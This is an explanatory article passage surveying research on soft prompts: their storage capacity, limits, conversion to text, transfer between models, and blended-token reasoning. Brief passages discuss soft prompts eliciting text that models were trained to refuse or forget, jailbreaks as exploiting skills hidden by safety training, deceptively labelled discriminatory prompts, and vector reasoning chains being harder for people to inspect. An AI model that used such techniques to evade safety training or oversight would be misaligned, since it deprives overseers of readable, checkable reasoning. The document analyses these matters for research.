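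The toy vocabulary with *cat* at (1, 1), *dog* at (5, 1) and *fish* at (1, 5) shows why this is harder with tokens. Suppose the loss at a point (a, b) is (a − 3)² + (b − 2)². At *cat* the loss is 5 and the slopes are −4 and −2, so a small increase in either coordinate lowers the loss. Increasing each by a tenth of the size of its slope gives (1.4, 1.2), where the loss is 3.2, and further steps approach (3, 2), where it is zero. A search limited to tokens cannot take the first step, because (1.4, 1.2) is not a token. It can only move to *dog*, where the loss is also 5, or to *fish*, where it is 13.

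In a real model, the gradient at one token poorly predicts the loss at another, because the tokens are far apart and the loss doesn't change linearly between them. Gradients can still suggest promising replacements, but the search has to test them. A good token in one position may also become a bad one when its neighbours change, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

### More than a thousand tokens from one vector

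In 2020, Subramani and colleagues used this kind of search to make an LSTM, an older type of language model, reproduce chosen sentences. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues tested how long the text could be. They trained a separate vector for each text, using texts from Project Gutenberg books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and random sequences of dictionary words. The table gives the longest texts for which a model got at least 99% of the tokens right.

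| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The figures for books and fan fiction are equal partly because Kuratov and colleagues tested only certain lengths, and the next one after 1,568 tokens was 2,048. The method also worked on Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer and has no attention layers. It reproduced up to 512 tokens of text from books.

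The vector's capacity, measured in bits, was nearly the same for all three kinds of text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector lowered the loss by about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. A model could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's loss without the vector was below the model's limit. More ordinary prose than random words fits within this limit because the model can predict much of the prose without the vector.

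A model can reproduce more text from more vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from sixteen vectors, a little less than sixteen times as many as it could from one.

Kuratov and colleagues measured the 99% accuracy by giving the model the correct preceding text before each prediction, so one mistake could not lead to others. A model that runs freely has to continue from its own mistakes. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,568-token texts. Accuracy was 99.96% with the correct text supplied, or less than one error per text on average, but 40% when the model ran freely. The free-running scores varied so widely that most texts must have come out either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong. In another set of runs, with about 99% accuracy when the correct text was supplied, nearly every text had an error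 in its first two tokens and the free-running score was below 1%.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened each text one token at a time and continued only while the model could reproduce all of it. If a model predicts every token correctly when given the correct preceding text, it also reproduces the text on its own, because its output at each step matches that preceding text. Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, so the original claim holds up fairly well under the stricter test. The newer Qwen3 8B averaged 774 tokens, and Gemma 3 4B only 214.

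Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, found vectors that made models reproduce shorter texts exactly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages from a recent blog post and a Spanish-language university website, the longer ones averaging over 200 tokens. GPT-2 reproduced none of the longer passages. All of these studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so nobody has shown how much text a vector can hold in the largest current models.

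### Hundreds of tokens at once

All these models still wrote one token at a time, using each token to help predict the next. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) made a model predict the whole text in a single pass. They trained two vectors, e and m, and gave the model the input [e, m, m, …, m], with as many positions as the text had tokens. The model then predicted a token at every position without having any of the text's other tokens as input.

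Llama 3.1 8B got at least 99% of the tokens right for texts of up to 724 tokens from books or fan fiction, and up to 512 tokens of random words. The limits were 362 and 256 for Llama 3.2 1B, and 128 and 90 for Pythia 1.4B. This is roughly half as much ordinary text as one vector can hold when the model writes token by token, but the model produces it about 279 times faster. Mezentsev and Oseledets say they know of no immediate practical use for the method.

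With only one vector, repeated at every position, the method failed on texts of just two tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model needs a separate vector to place its attention on. A simpler reason is that identical inputs at every position must also give identical outputs. Llama uses position only to set the attention weights, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights are. Adding e at the front allows the outputs to differ, because each later position can mix e and m in different proportions.

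Many texts can share the same vector m, with only e changing. With a shared m, the search was harder, and Llama 3.1 8B could be made to write 362 tokens of ordinary text instead of 724.

### How much could fit

The counting argument for text prompts also gives an upper limit for stored vectors. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. If the model always picks the most probable token, each vector produces one text. A token chosen at random from GPT-J's vocabulary of 50,257 carries log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. One vector can therefore specify at most 65,536 / 15.6 ≈ 4,200 random tokens. In general,

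number of random tokens ≤ (coordinates × bits per coordinate) / log₂(vocabulary size)

The limit applies to arbitrary text. Predictable text can be much longer, because making a model repeat one word until its context is full takes very little information.

Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each random token takes about 17 bits, which lowers the limit to about 3,860 tokens. The 792 tokens of random words that Kuratov and colleagues measured are about a fifth of that. Comparing bits is fairer, since random words are easier than random tokens. A rare word takes several tokens, and the later ones are partly predictable from the earlier ones. The vector lowered the loss by about 4,500 bits out of a possible 65,536, or 7%, which would be enough for only about 270 random tokens.

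Some of the capacity probably goes unused because of limits in the search method. When Tarasov and colleagues confined the search for each text to a small slice of the space, the average rose from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and from 214 to 697 for Gemma 3 4B. The published figures are therefore better read as researchers' results so far than as fixed properties of the models.

Searches from different starting points end at very different vectors for the same text. These duplicates also use up capacity, because a vector that produces one text cannot stand for another. Kuratov and colleagues found errors somewhere along every straight line they checked between two vectors for the same text.

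The network also has to decode the text from the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3 8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. The shortened model reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, and 625 with eight.

Kuratov and colleagues describe the compression as about 1,500-fold, but they are counting input positions. The vector takes up slightly more disk space than the plain text it replaces, whereas an ordinary compression program makes the text about half as large.

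### Output that was never in the model

The models can't have memorised the fan fiction, which appeared after their release, or the random word sequences, which didn't exist until Kuratov and colleagues generated them. The vectors supplied the information that the models' general ability to predict text could not. So a soft prompt can carry information into a model and make it write text that was never stored there.

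A soft prompt can make even an untrained network perform a task. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found that soft prompts made small transformers with random weights predict the flips of a biased coin well. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved more generally that, with the right soft prompt, a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth ones. The prompt in effect contains known values, and the network predicts a new value by averaging them with more weight on the nearby ones, which imitates a classical statistical method.

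At about 3 bits per token of ordinary prose, one vector can hold an answer of several hundred words. This complicates any experiment in which a soft prompt makes a model write something it was trained to refuse or forget. If researchers trained the vector on that same answer, the answer may have come from the vector rather than from the model.

Two checks would help show whether an answer comes from the model or from the vector. Researchers could train the vector on some questions and test it on others, as Lester and colleagues did with their comprehension tasks. A correct answer that was not used in training must come mostly from the model. They could also train vectors to produce invented answers of the same length as the true ones. If the invented answers are just as easy to produce, success with the true ones is only weak evidence that the model already contained them.

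A vector can make a model recite a text, but it doesn't seem to let the model use the text. Sastre and Rosá could not get their models to do anything with the stored passages except repeat them. Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before the text it encoded and asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose the most sensible of four continuations. Although the model still had the original text, its accuracy fell from 62% to 41%. Guessing would give 25%. On a test that required the model to write its answers, the score dropped to nearly zero. A random vector in the same place did almost no harm.

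To find the cause, Tarasov and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the vector in one group of layers at a time. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy but left the model unable to recite the text. Blocking it in the later layers, which attended to the vector most, made little difference. The vector seems to work by taking over the early processing, which leaves the model unable to do much else.

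### What a soft prompt cannot teach

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that trained vectors can't teach a model every task, even if they can make it write any text. In their view, the vectors can bring out skills the model already has but may not be able to teach it tasks that require new patterns of attention.

Their argument starts with what happens in an attention layer when someone adds a vector s at the front. Each later position i now gives some share aᵢ of its attention to s. The shares must still add up to one, so all the others shrink by the same factor, 1 − aᵢ. If a word gave 60% of its attention to one neighbour and 40% to another, and s takes half, the neighbours get 30% and 20%. The ratio is still three to two. The layer's output at that position becomes

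tᵢ′ = aᵢ W s + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

where tᵢ is the old output and W is a fixed matrix of the model. The added part, W s, points in the same direction whatever the user has written. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the ratio itself.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers they had trained on lists of digits. They used vectors in every layer, so where this method fails, soft prompts, which are less expressive, should fail too.

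| What the model had learned | Task for the trained vectors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Sorting either way, adding 1 or adding 2, at random | Any one of these four | 90–98% |
| The same four, in a deeper model | Sorting in ascending order and adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four, in a deeper model | Counting how often each digit occurs | 1% |

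Fine-tuning taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. The number of trainable values does not explain the failures. In a separate test on the counting task, small adjustments to the weights reached 92%, while trained vectors with the same number of values scored 0%.

These results are compatible with the storage experiments because a model reciting a fixed text needs to produce only one output and can ignore the user's input, whereas a new task requires it to treat inputs it has never seen in a new way. Petrov and colleagues did construct a transformer in which one vector can select any text of a given length, and another in which one vector can select any rule for turning one input token into one output token. But in both, the vector is a list of the answers, and they designed the network to look them up.

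It is less clear how far the limits apply to real models. The formula describes the layer where the vector enters, but that layer's output changes the inputs to the next layer, which can alter the attention ratios there, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured significant changes to the attention patterns of language models and concluded that some other weakness must explain the method's poor results. Petrov and colleagues called trained vectors "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning in 2023, but softened this to "potentially less expressive" in the revised 2024 abstract.

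There are proofs on the other side as well. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* shows that trained vectors in front of a single attention head are enough to approximate any continuous function. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, object that earlier proofs of this kind rely on transformers with specially chosen weights. One such construction would need a prompt with more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two short examples. (The universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.)

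Meyer and colleagues prove that, for every transformer, the number of input–output pairs the model can memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the vectors' size is bounded, this number cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however long the prompt is. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had already shown that adding more vectors does not always help a transformer with one layer.

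Genewein and colleagues found a different kind of limit in their coin-flip experiments. They trained networks on coins with every possible bias, then looked for prompts that would prepare them for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors produced the best possible predictions, better than any sequence of six real flips did. But no soft prompt could prepare the network for a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be 20% or 80%, although changing the weights could. Under their theory, a prompt works like evidence about which coin is in use, and more evidence tends to single out one coin.

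Petrov and colleagues conclude from their results that if prompts and trained vectors cannot create new skills, an attack that gets a model to misbehave must use a skill the model already had, and safety training has only hidden that skill. This is plausible for general abilities such as writing working code or giving instructions in fluent English, but it does not follow for a specific fact or passage, because the trained vector itself can supply it.

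## Can such a vector be turned back into words?

Many people use language models through services that accept only text, so they cannot send a vector. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason most research on attacks had left vectors out. A result obtained with vectors applies to such a service only if some text has the same effect.

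Turning vectors into words would also let people inspect a soft prompt. Someone who buys a trained prompt for ranking job applications receives several thousand numbers and can't tell from them what criteria the model will use. An inspector needs a description that is both readable and true, although nonsense text is good enough for use with a text-only service if it works.

### Rounding to the nearest token

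The simplest conversion replaces each vector with the closest row of the embedding matrix. The toy vocabulary shows how this can fail. The search started at *cat*, where the loss was 5, and moved toward (3, 2), where the loss is zero. After ten steps of the same kind, the vector is at about (2.79, 1.89) and the loss is 0.06.

| Token | Distance from the vector | Loss at the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
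| *cat* (1, 1) | 2.0 | 5 |
| *dog* (5, 1) | 2.4 | 5 |
| *fish* (1, 5) | 3.6 | 13 |

Rounding gives *cat*, which brings the loss back to 5 and erases the improvement from the search. No other token has a lower loss.

Real models give similar results. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues trained soft prompts to make models complete facts, such as the city where Dante was born. BERT, an early Google model, got 48% of the facts right with these prompts, but only 1% after the prompts were rounded to tokens. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 27%. When training started from the vectors of real words, the trained vectors always rounded back to those words. When it started from random numbers, the prompts for several different types of fact rounded to the same tokens.

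High-dimensional geometry helps explain why the starting word stays nearest. In a space with many dimensions, a random move is roughly at right angles to the directions of the other tokens. If a GPT-J vector moves 3 units this way, and the other tokens are about 1.42 from its starting token, it ends up about √(3² + 1.42²) ≈ 3.3 from them, so the starting token is still the nearest. This is only a rough guide, because a search does not move at random. But a displacement of just 1 was enough to erase a word's definition in GPT-J, so a vector's nearest token can easily be a word whose meaning it no longer has.

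Rounding also discards a lot of information. One vector gave Llama 3.1 8B as much information as about 270 random tokens, and rounding replaces that vector with a single token.

Rounding trained vectors to their nearest tokens sometimes keeps part of their benefit. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used one to three trained vectors per task to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. On six of eight tasks, the rounded prompt beat having no prompt and kept about a third of the gain. On the other two it did worse than no prompt, so it kept about a quarter of the gain overall. These figures may overstate how much of the training's effect survives rounding, because the nearest token was usually the one the search had started from, and inserting that token without any training might also have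 helped a little.

### Keeping the search close to real tokens

If rounding at the end loses the effect, the search can favour real tokens from the start. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) did this by blending all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusting their weights instead of the vector's coordinates. Their method also pushes the weights at each position towards a single token. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on *cat*, *dog* and *fish* give the vector (1.04, 1.04), so replacing it with *cat* changes very little. At the end, the method treats the weights as probabilities, draws several texts from them and tests which ones work. The resulting texts misled the classifiers they were made for and other classifiers too.

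In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) round the vector to its nearest token at every step, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the unrounded vector. In the toy example, the ordinary search slows down as it nears (3, 2) and never leaves the region closest to *cat*. With repeated rounding, the slopes stay at −4 and −2 as long as *cat* is the nearest token, so the vector moves the same distance each step. On the sixth step it reaches (3.4, 2.2), which is closer to *dog*, so the search can evaluate a new token. Here *dog* is no better than *cat*, but a real vocabulary has far more tokens to try.

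Wen and colleagues used this method to find eight-token descriptions of pictures, which they gave to an image generator. The resulting images resembled the originals about as closely as those from a tool that combined a captioning model with a large bank of keywords. The descriptions mixed gibberish with apt words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture containing both.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, had less luck with language. They tried the same method on T5-small with yes-or-no questions about a passage. It scored 38%, the same as no prompt, against 62% for an ordinary soft prompt. (The two scores add up to 100%, so the model may simply have been answering "no" every time in one case and "yes" every time in the other.)

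Patel and colleagues then tested whether a prompt made of real tokens could also be readable. They used a method that learns by trial and error to write five-token prompts for judging film reviews, and added a reward for text that GPT-2 XL found predictable. Without this reward, the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" reached 81% accuracy. With a small reward, accuracy fell to 71% and the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is hardly more readable. Rewarding predictability alone reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. Their experiments used small models from the GPT-2 era and a crude measure of readability, so "fundamental" seems too strong. The experiments do show that a prompt made entirely of English words can work even when a reader can make no sense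 of it.

### Working prompts with the wrong words

Nearest words can also form a perfectly readable instruction that has nothing to do with what the prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to produce such prompts on purpose. They took five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and 62 unrelated target texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large text collection, including a piece of computer code. For each combination of task and text, they trained a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large to minimise

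task loss + γ × (squared distance from the target text's embeddings)

where γ sets how strongly the search pulls the vectors towards the text. They also trained prompts of the same length without the second term.

| Task | Accuracy without a target text | Accuracy with one | Overlap of nearest words with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
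| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

One prompt sorted news with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. The nearest words can contradict the task, as when a prompt for classifying a review's sentiment reads as an instruction to reverse that sentiment. Khashabi and colleagues also tried target texts that correctly described the task, but the resulting prompts were no more accurate than the ones with irrelevant texts.

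Rounding sends a whole region of vectors to the same token. In the toy vocabulary, every point whose coordinates are both below 3 rounds to *cat*, including (2.9, 2), where the loss is 0.01, and (−7, 1), where it is 101. In a real model, each region has thousands of dimensions, and later layers can respond very differently to vectors within it. The drop in accuracy shrank from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest, so misleading prompts may be easier to find for bigger models. Very short prompts matched the target text less closely, with an overlap of under 60% for prompts of only four vectors.

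These prompts came from a deliberate search that started at the target text, so they don't show that ordinary training produces convincing but false instructions. Rakotonirina and colleagues' results suggest that the nearest words after ordinary training mostly reflect the starting point. In both cases, the nearest words are a poor guide to what the vector does.

Khashabi and colleagues describe how a dishonest seller could exploit this. A company might sell a soft prompt that ranks job applications and discriminates against a minority, and reassure customers by showing them that the words nearest to the prompt's vectors describe a fair ranking. A customer's own tests might miss the discrimination if they included nobody from that minority.

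### Asking a model for a description

Newer methods treat the soft prompt as a whole and have a model describe it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run the model on the soft prompt and save the internal vectors from one layer. They then give the model a list of example task descriptions, with the saved vectors inserted at placeholders at the end, and the model continues the list with a description of its own. For a prompt trained on film reviews, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions were generally more accurate for prompts that performed better.

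The method also revealed some shortcuts that prompts had learned. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on a dataset in which certain words happen to go with certain answers, then asked for a description of the features each prompt relied on. When the description included one of these words, the model tended to favour the associated answer if that word appeared in the input, but there was no such bias on average for words the description left out. An inspector would find these shortcuts more useful to know than the name of the task.

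But the method depends heavily on which layers are used, and many choices produce nonsense. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a translator. They made soft prompts for 539 language tasks, paired each with the task's written instructions, and taught the translator to produce the instructions from the vectors. They then tested it on tasks it had not seen, using each translation as a prompt and measuring how far the wording of the resulting answers overlapped with the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, which is 32% of the soft prompts' score. Ramati and colleagues' method reached 13%. The translations worked at least as well on GPT-4o mini, which outsiders can reach only through text.

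The 32% may understate how good the translations are. On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2. Much of the gap probably comes from details that a soft prompt conveys and a short instruction omits, such as the exact form of the answers. On the other hand, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations per prompt and kept the one that worked best on the task's own training examples, which an inspector who doesn't know the task couldn't do. Some translations were fluent but wrong. A prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale was translated as an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, retweets and information.

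Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the translator describes the task but not how the model solves it, because the training data contained only task descriptions. Those descriptions were also honest, so the results don't show whether the translator would expose the dishonest seller's prompt.

*Your Model Already Knows* found that a model's description of its own soft prompt depends on the context. In a small experiment, ten vectors made Qwen3-VL-2B add or multiply the numbers that followed. The nearest token to every vector was the same musical symbol, whichever operation the prompt was for. When asked about the vectors alone, the model wrote fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the question also included numbers, as in training, it often named the right operation. But it tended to describe the prompt for adding single digits as one for continuing a sequence, even though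 the model gave the right sum 96% of the time with that prompt.

The same work shows why such descriptions need a control. For the object-finding tasks, the model described the training images with the soft prompt present, and a summary of these descriptions was used as a text prompt. This raised the detection score to 12.5 out of 100, from 10.8 for a prompt with only the object names, but the same procedure without the soft prompt reached 12.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from describing the images, and little from the soft prompt.

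### Moving a vector to another model

A soft prompt might also work on a second model without being converted to text. This is impossible if the two models use vectors of different lengths, and it can fail even if the lengths match. Suppose someone swaps the two coordinates of every token in the toy vocabulary and makes the matching swap in all the later weights. The new model gives the same reply to every text, but the vector (5, 1), which used to be *dog*, is now *fish*. When two models are trained separately, nothing makes a given coordinate mean the same thing in both.

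Rakotonirina and colleagues moved their soft prompts between seven models with 768-coordinate embeddings. Accuracy was 40–48% on the model a prompt was trained for and below 5% on almost all the others. The exceptions were pairs in which one model was a smaller copy trained to imitate the other. For example, prompts trained for RoBERTa still scored 40% on DistilRoBERTa. The researchers think this is because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's.

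Vector prompts transfer partially between successive versions of a model. *Your Model Already Knows* moved its Qwen3-VL-8B prompts unchanged to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where they raised the average score from 9.9 to 10.7, compared with 14.7 on the original model. The effect varied widely across tasks, with the prompts helping on 13 and hurting on 7. On the new model, the vectors still did better than their own text descriptions on 18 of the 20 tasks.

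A shared embedding matrix doesn't guarantee success either. Wen and colleagues trained soft prompts to match pictures, as scored by CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. They then used the prompts in an image generator with the same text encoder. The generated images resembled the original pictures much less than images generated from real tokens did, with a similarity of 0.41 against 0.70 on one dataset. The vectors had apparently been fitted to CLIP's scoring in ways that did little to help the generator reproduce the pictures.

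Researchers have also tried to convert vectors from one model's space to another's. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a projection between models, and also found that starting from one model's prompts could speed up training on another. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) worked out the conversion from the two embedding matrices alone. In the toy case, comparing where *cat*, *dog* and *fish* lie in each model is enough to discover the swap. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) used a shared space of relative positions and could combine prompts from several source models. Comparing embedding matrices requires access to both, which rules out models with secret weights.

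Text found by a search can at least be typed into any model, though it may not work there. Rakotonirina and colleagues also searched for five-token text prompts. The prompts found with BERT scored 50% on BERT, 32% on the largest T5 they tested and 5% on GPT-2. When BERT proposed the candidates and T5 chose among them, the average over 15 models rose from 27% to 29%, but other pairings raised it less or lowered it.

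## Why do some systems feed blended tokens to a model on purpose?

When the software draws a token from a model's probabilities, it discards almost all of the information in them. Suppose the model gives *cat* a probability of 0.5, *dog* 0.3 and *fish* 0.2, and the software draws *cat*. The next input is then the same as if *cat* had a probability of 0.99, although later positions can recover some of the lost detail through attention.

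The loss matters most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One unlucky token choice can start an unproductive line of reasoning, so since 2024 researchers have tried feeding back vectors that keep more of the information. However, a chain of vectors is much harder to check than a chain of words, which people can read.

### Mixture of Inputs

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, kept the sampling and changed only what goes back into the model. In their method, Mixture of Inputs, the software draws a token and adds it to the text as usual. It then blends that token with the alternatives and feeds back the blended token. The model needs no retraining. Token i gets the weight

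wᵢ = [H pᵢ + (β + 1 − H) yᵢ] / (β + 1)

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, and yᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. The operator chooses β, and a larger β favours the sampled token. H measures the model's uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_V log p_V) / log V

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all V tokens are equally probable. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, with the probabilities as a prior belief, the sampled token as one observation, and the weights as the average belief after that observation.

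In the toy vocabulary of three tokens, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give H ≈ 0.94. With β = 1 and *cat* as the sampled token, the weights are

- *cat*: (0.94 × 0.5 + 1.06) / 2 ≈ 0.77
- *dog*: (0.94 × 0.3) / 2 ≈ 0.14
- *fish*: (0.94 × 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.09

The model therefore receives a vector at about (1.6, 1.4) instead of *cat*'s own (1, 1).

A real vocabulary makes the blend much weaker. If the same three candidates belong to a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, log V is far larger and H drops to about 0.09. *Cat* then gets a weight of 0.98, and the other two share the remaining 0.02.

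Zhuang and colleagues tested four open-weight models on competition maths (AIME), arithmetic puzzles (Count Down 4), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The table gives average scores in per cent. In the third column, each token's weight is its probability, with no extra weight for the sampled token.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Probabilities alone | Mixture of Inputs |
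| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 72.9 | 61.0 | 74.2 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.1 | 47.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.3 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

Mixture of Inputs raised 15 of the 16 scores and slowed generation by less than 4%. However, the gains are small, and the comparison slightly favours the new method. On AIME and Count Down 4, Zhuang and colleagues reported each method's score at its best settings, and they had six times as many combinations to choose from for Mixture of Inputs because it has an extra setting, β. They report that the advantage persists when averaged over all settings. They used fixed settings on the other two benchmarks, but two of the four gains on GPQA-Diamond were only half a point, or one question out of 198.

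Scores on Count Down 4 improved the most, by 6.7 points for DAPO-Qwen-32B, and were best with β above 1, which brings the blend even closer to the sampled token. Zhuang and colleagues think such puzzles benefit from a focused search. It is still odd that the largest gain came from a setting that keeps so little of the information the method is meant to preserve.

### Feeding back the average

In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) replace the sampled token with a weighted average of token vectors while the model reasons. Their method keeps the most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and uses these as the weights. For *cat*, *dog* and *fish*, this average is the point (2.2, 1.8). When the most probable token is the marker that ends the thinking phase, the software returns to ordinary sampling, so the final answer is normal text.

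Zhang and colleagues argue that this lets the model follow many lines of reasoning at once. The probability of an answer y to a question x is an average over every possible first token t:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Each term needs its own run of the model, and the number of runs multiplies with every further token. Soft Thinking replaces the average of these results with the result of one run on the average input. This is accurate only if the model's output changes linearly between tokens. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after *cat* and 0.1 after *dog*, an even blend should give 0.5, but a real model might give 0.85. In the experiments with apples and bananas, much of the change happened in a short stretch of the line between the tokens, so the approximation may often be poor.

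The reported results were still good. On four maths and science benchmarks, QwQ-32B's average score rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and two DeepSeek models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. Correct solutions were 12–22% shorter. On programming tasks, every model gained less than a point.

These gains depend on an extra rule. The models had never seen blended tokens in training, and long chains of them tended to collapse into repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore ended the thinking phase early once the model had been very sure of its next token for many steps in a row. With this rule, QwQ-32B solved 83.3% of the AIME problems from 2024. Without it, the score was 73.3%, below the 76.9% for ordinary sampling. Neither of the ordinary baselines had an early stop, so it is unclear how much the blends contributed. (The 2024 set has 30 problems, so 83.3% is 25 of them.)

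### Mostly the likeliest token

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same code on eight benchmarks and found that Soft Thinking usually did worse than ordinary sampling. QwQ-32B's average score fell from 82.4% to 80.1%, and Skywork-OR1-32B's fell from 83.0% to 79.2%.

To find out why, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and compared its next-token probabilities when given the blend, the blend's most likely token alone, and its second most likely token alone. The blend gave almost the same probabilities as the most likely token, and usually very different probabilities from the second. That alone proves little, because one token often has nearly all the weight, which makes the blend almost identical to that token's embedding.

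A more demanding test used steps where the two leading tokens pointed to different continuations. Wu and colleagues gave the tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and converted the network's internal values into tokens after each layer. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but in later layers almost only the 0.6 token's continuation remained. There were similarly sharp boundaries between GPT-J's definitions of blended words.

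Soft Thinking also makes no random choices, so the same prompt always produces the same chain. If the model mainly follows the most likely token at each step, the result is close to always picking that token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Soft Thinking's chains did resemble such text more than sampled chains did.

### Putting the randomness back

Wu and colleagues then restored the random choice while keeping the blend. Their best version adds a random number gᵢ, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability:

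wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

The setting τ controls how even the blend is. As τ approaches zero, the token with the largest sum gets all the weight, and the method becomes ordinary sampling. Suppose the random numbers for *cat*, *dog* and *fish* are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. With τ = 0.5, the weights change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.23, 0.75 and 0.02, so the blend is mostly *dog* this time.

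This version raised one DeepSeek model's average score from 78.5% with ordinary sampling to 79.6%. The largest gains were on GPQA-Diamond, where QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B each improved by about five points. Like Mixture of Inputs, this version feeds back a vector weighted towards a randomly drawn token. Most of its improvement over plain Soft Thinking therefore seems to come from the random draw, and the blend adds perhaps a point or two.

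Randomness also makes reinforcement learning possible. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The attempts have to differ, but plain Soft Thinking produces the same one every time. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) therefore adds noise to each blended vector. According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), that method worked best when the trained model used ordinary tokens at test time. The second paper also blends tokens mainly during training, to make the model try a wider range of solutions.

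*SofT-GRPO* (2025), which uses Gumbel noise, claims in its title an advantage over reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens. But it too describes a collapse, in which reasoning degrades or repeats after the model receives unfamiliar blends. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone can teach models to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel, because it strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, and they found no model that reasons in parallel. They suggest changing the original training or the architecture instead.

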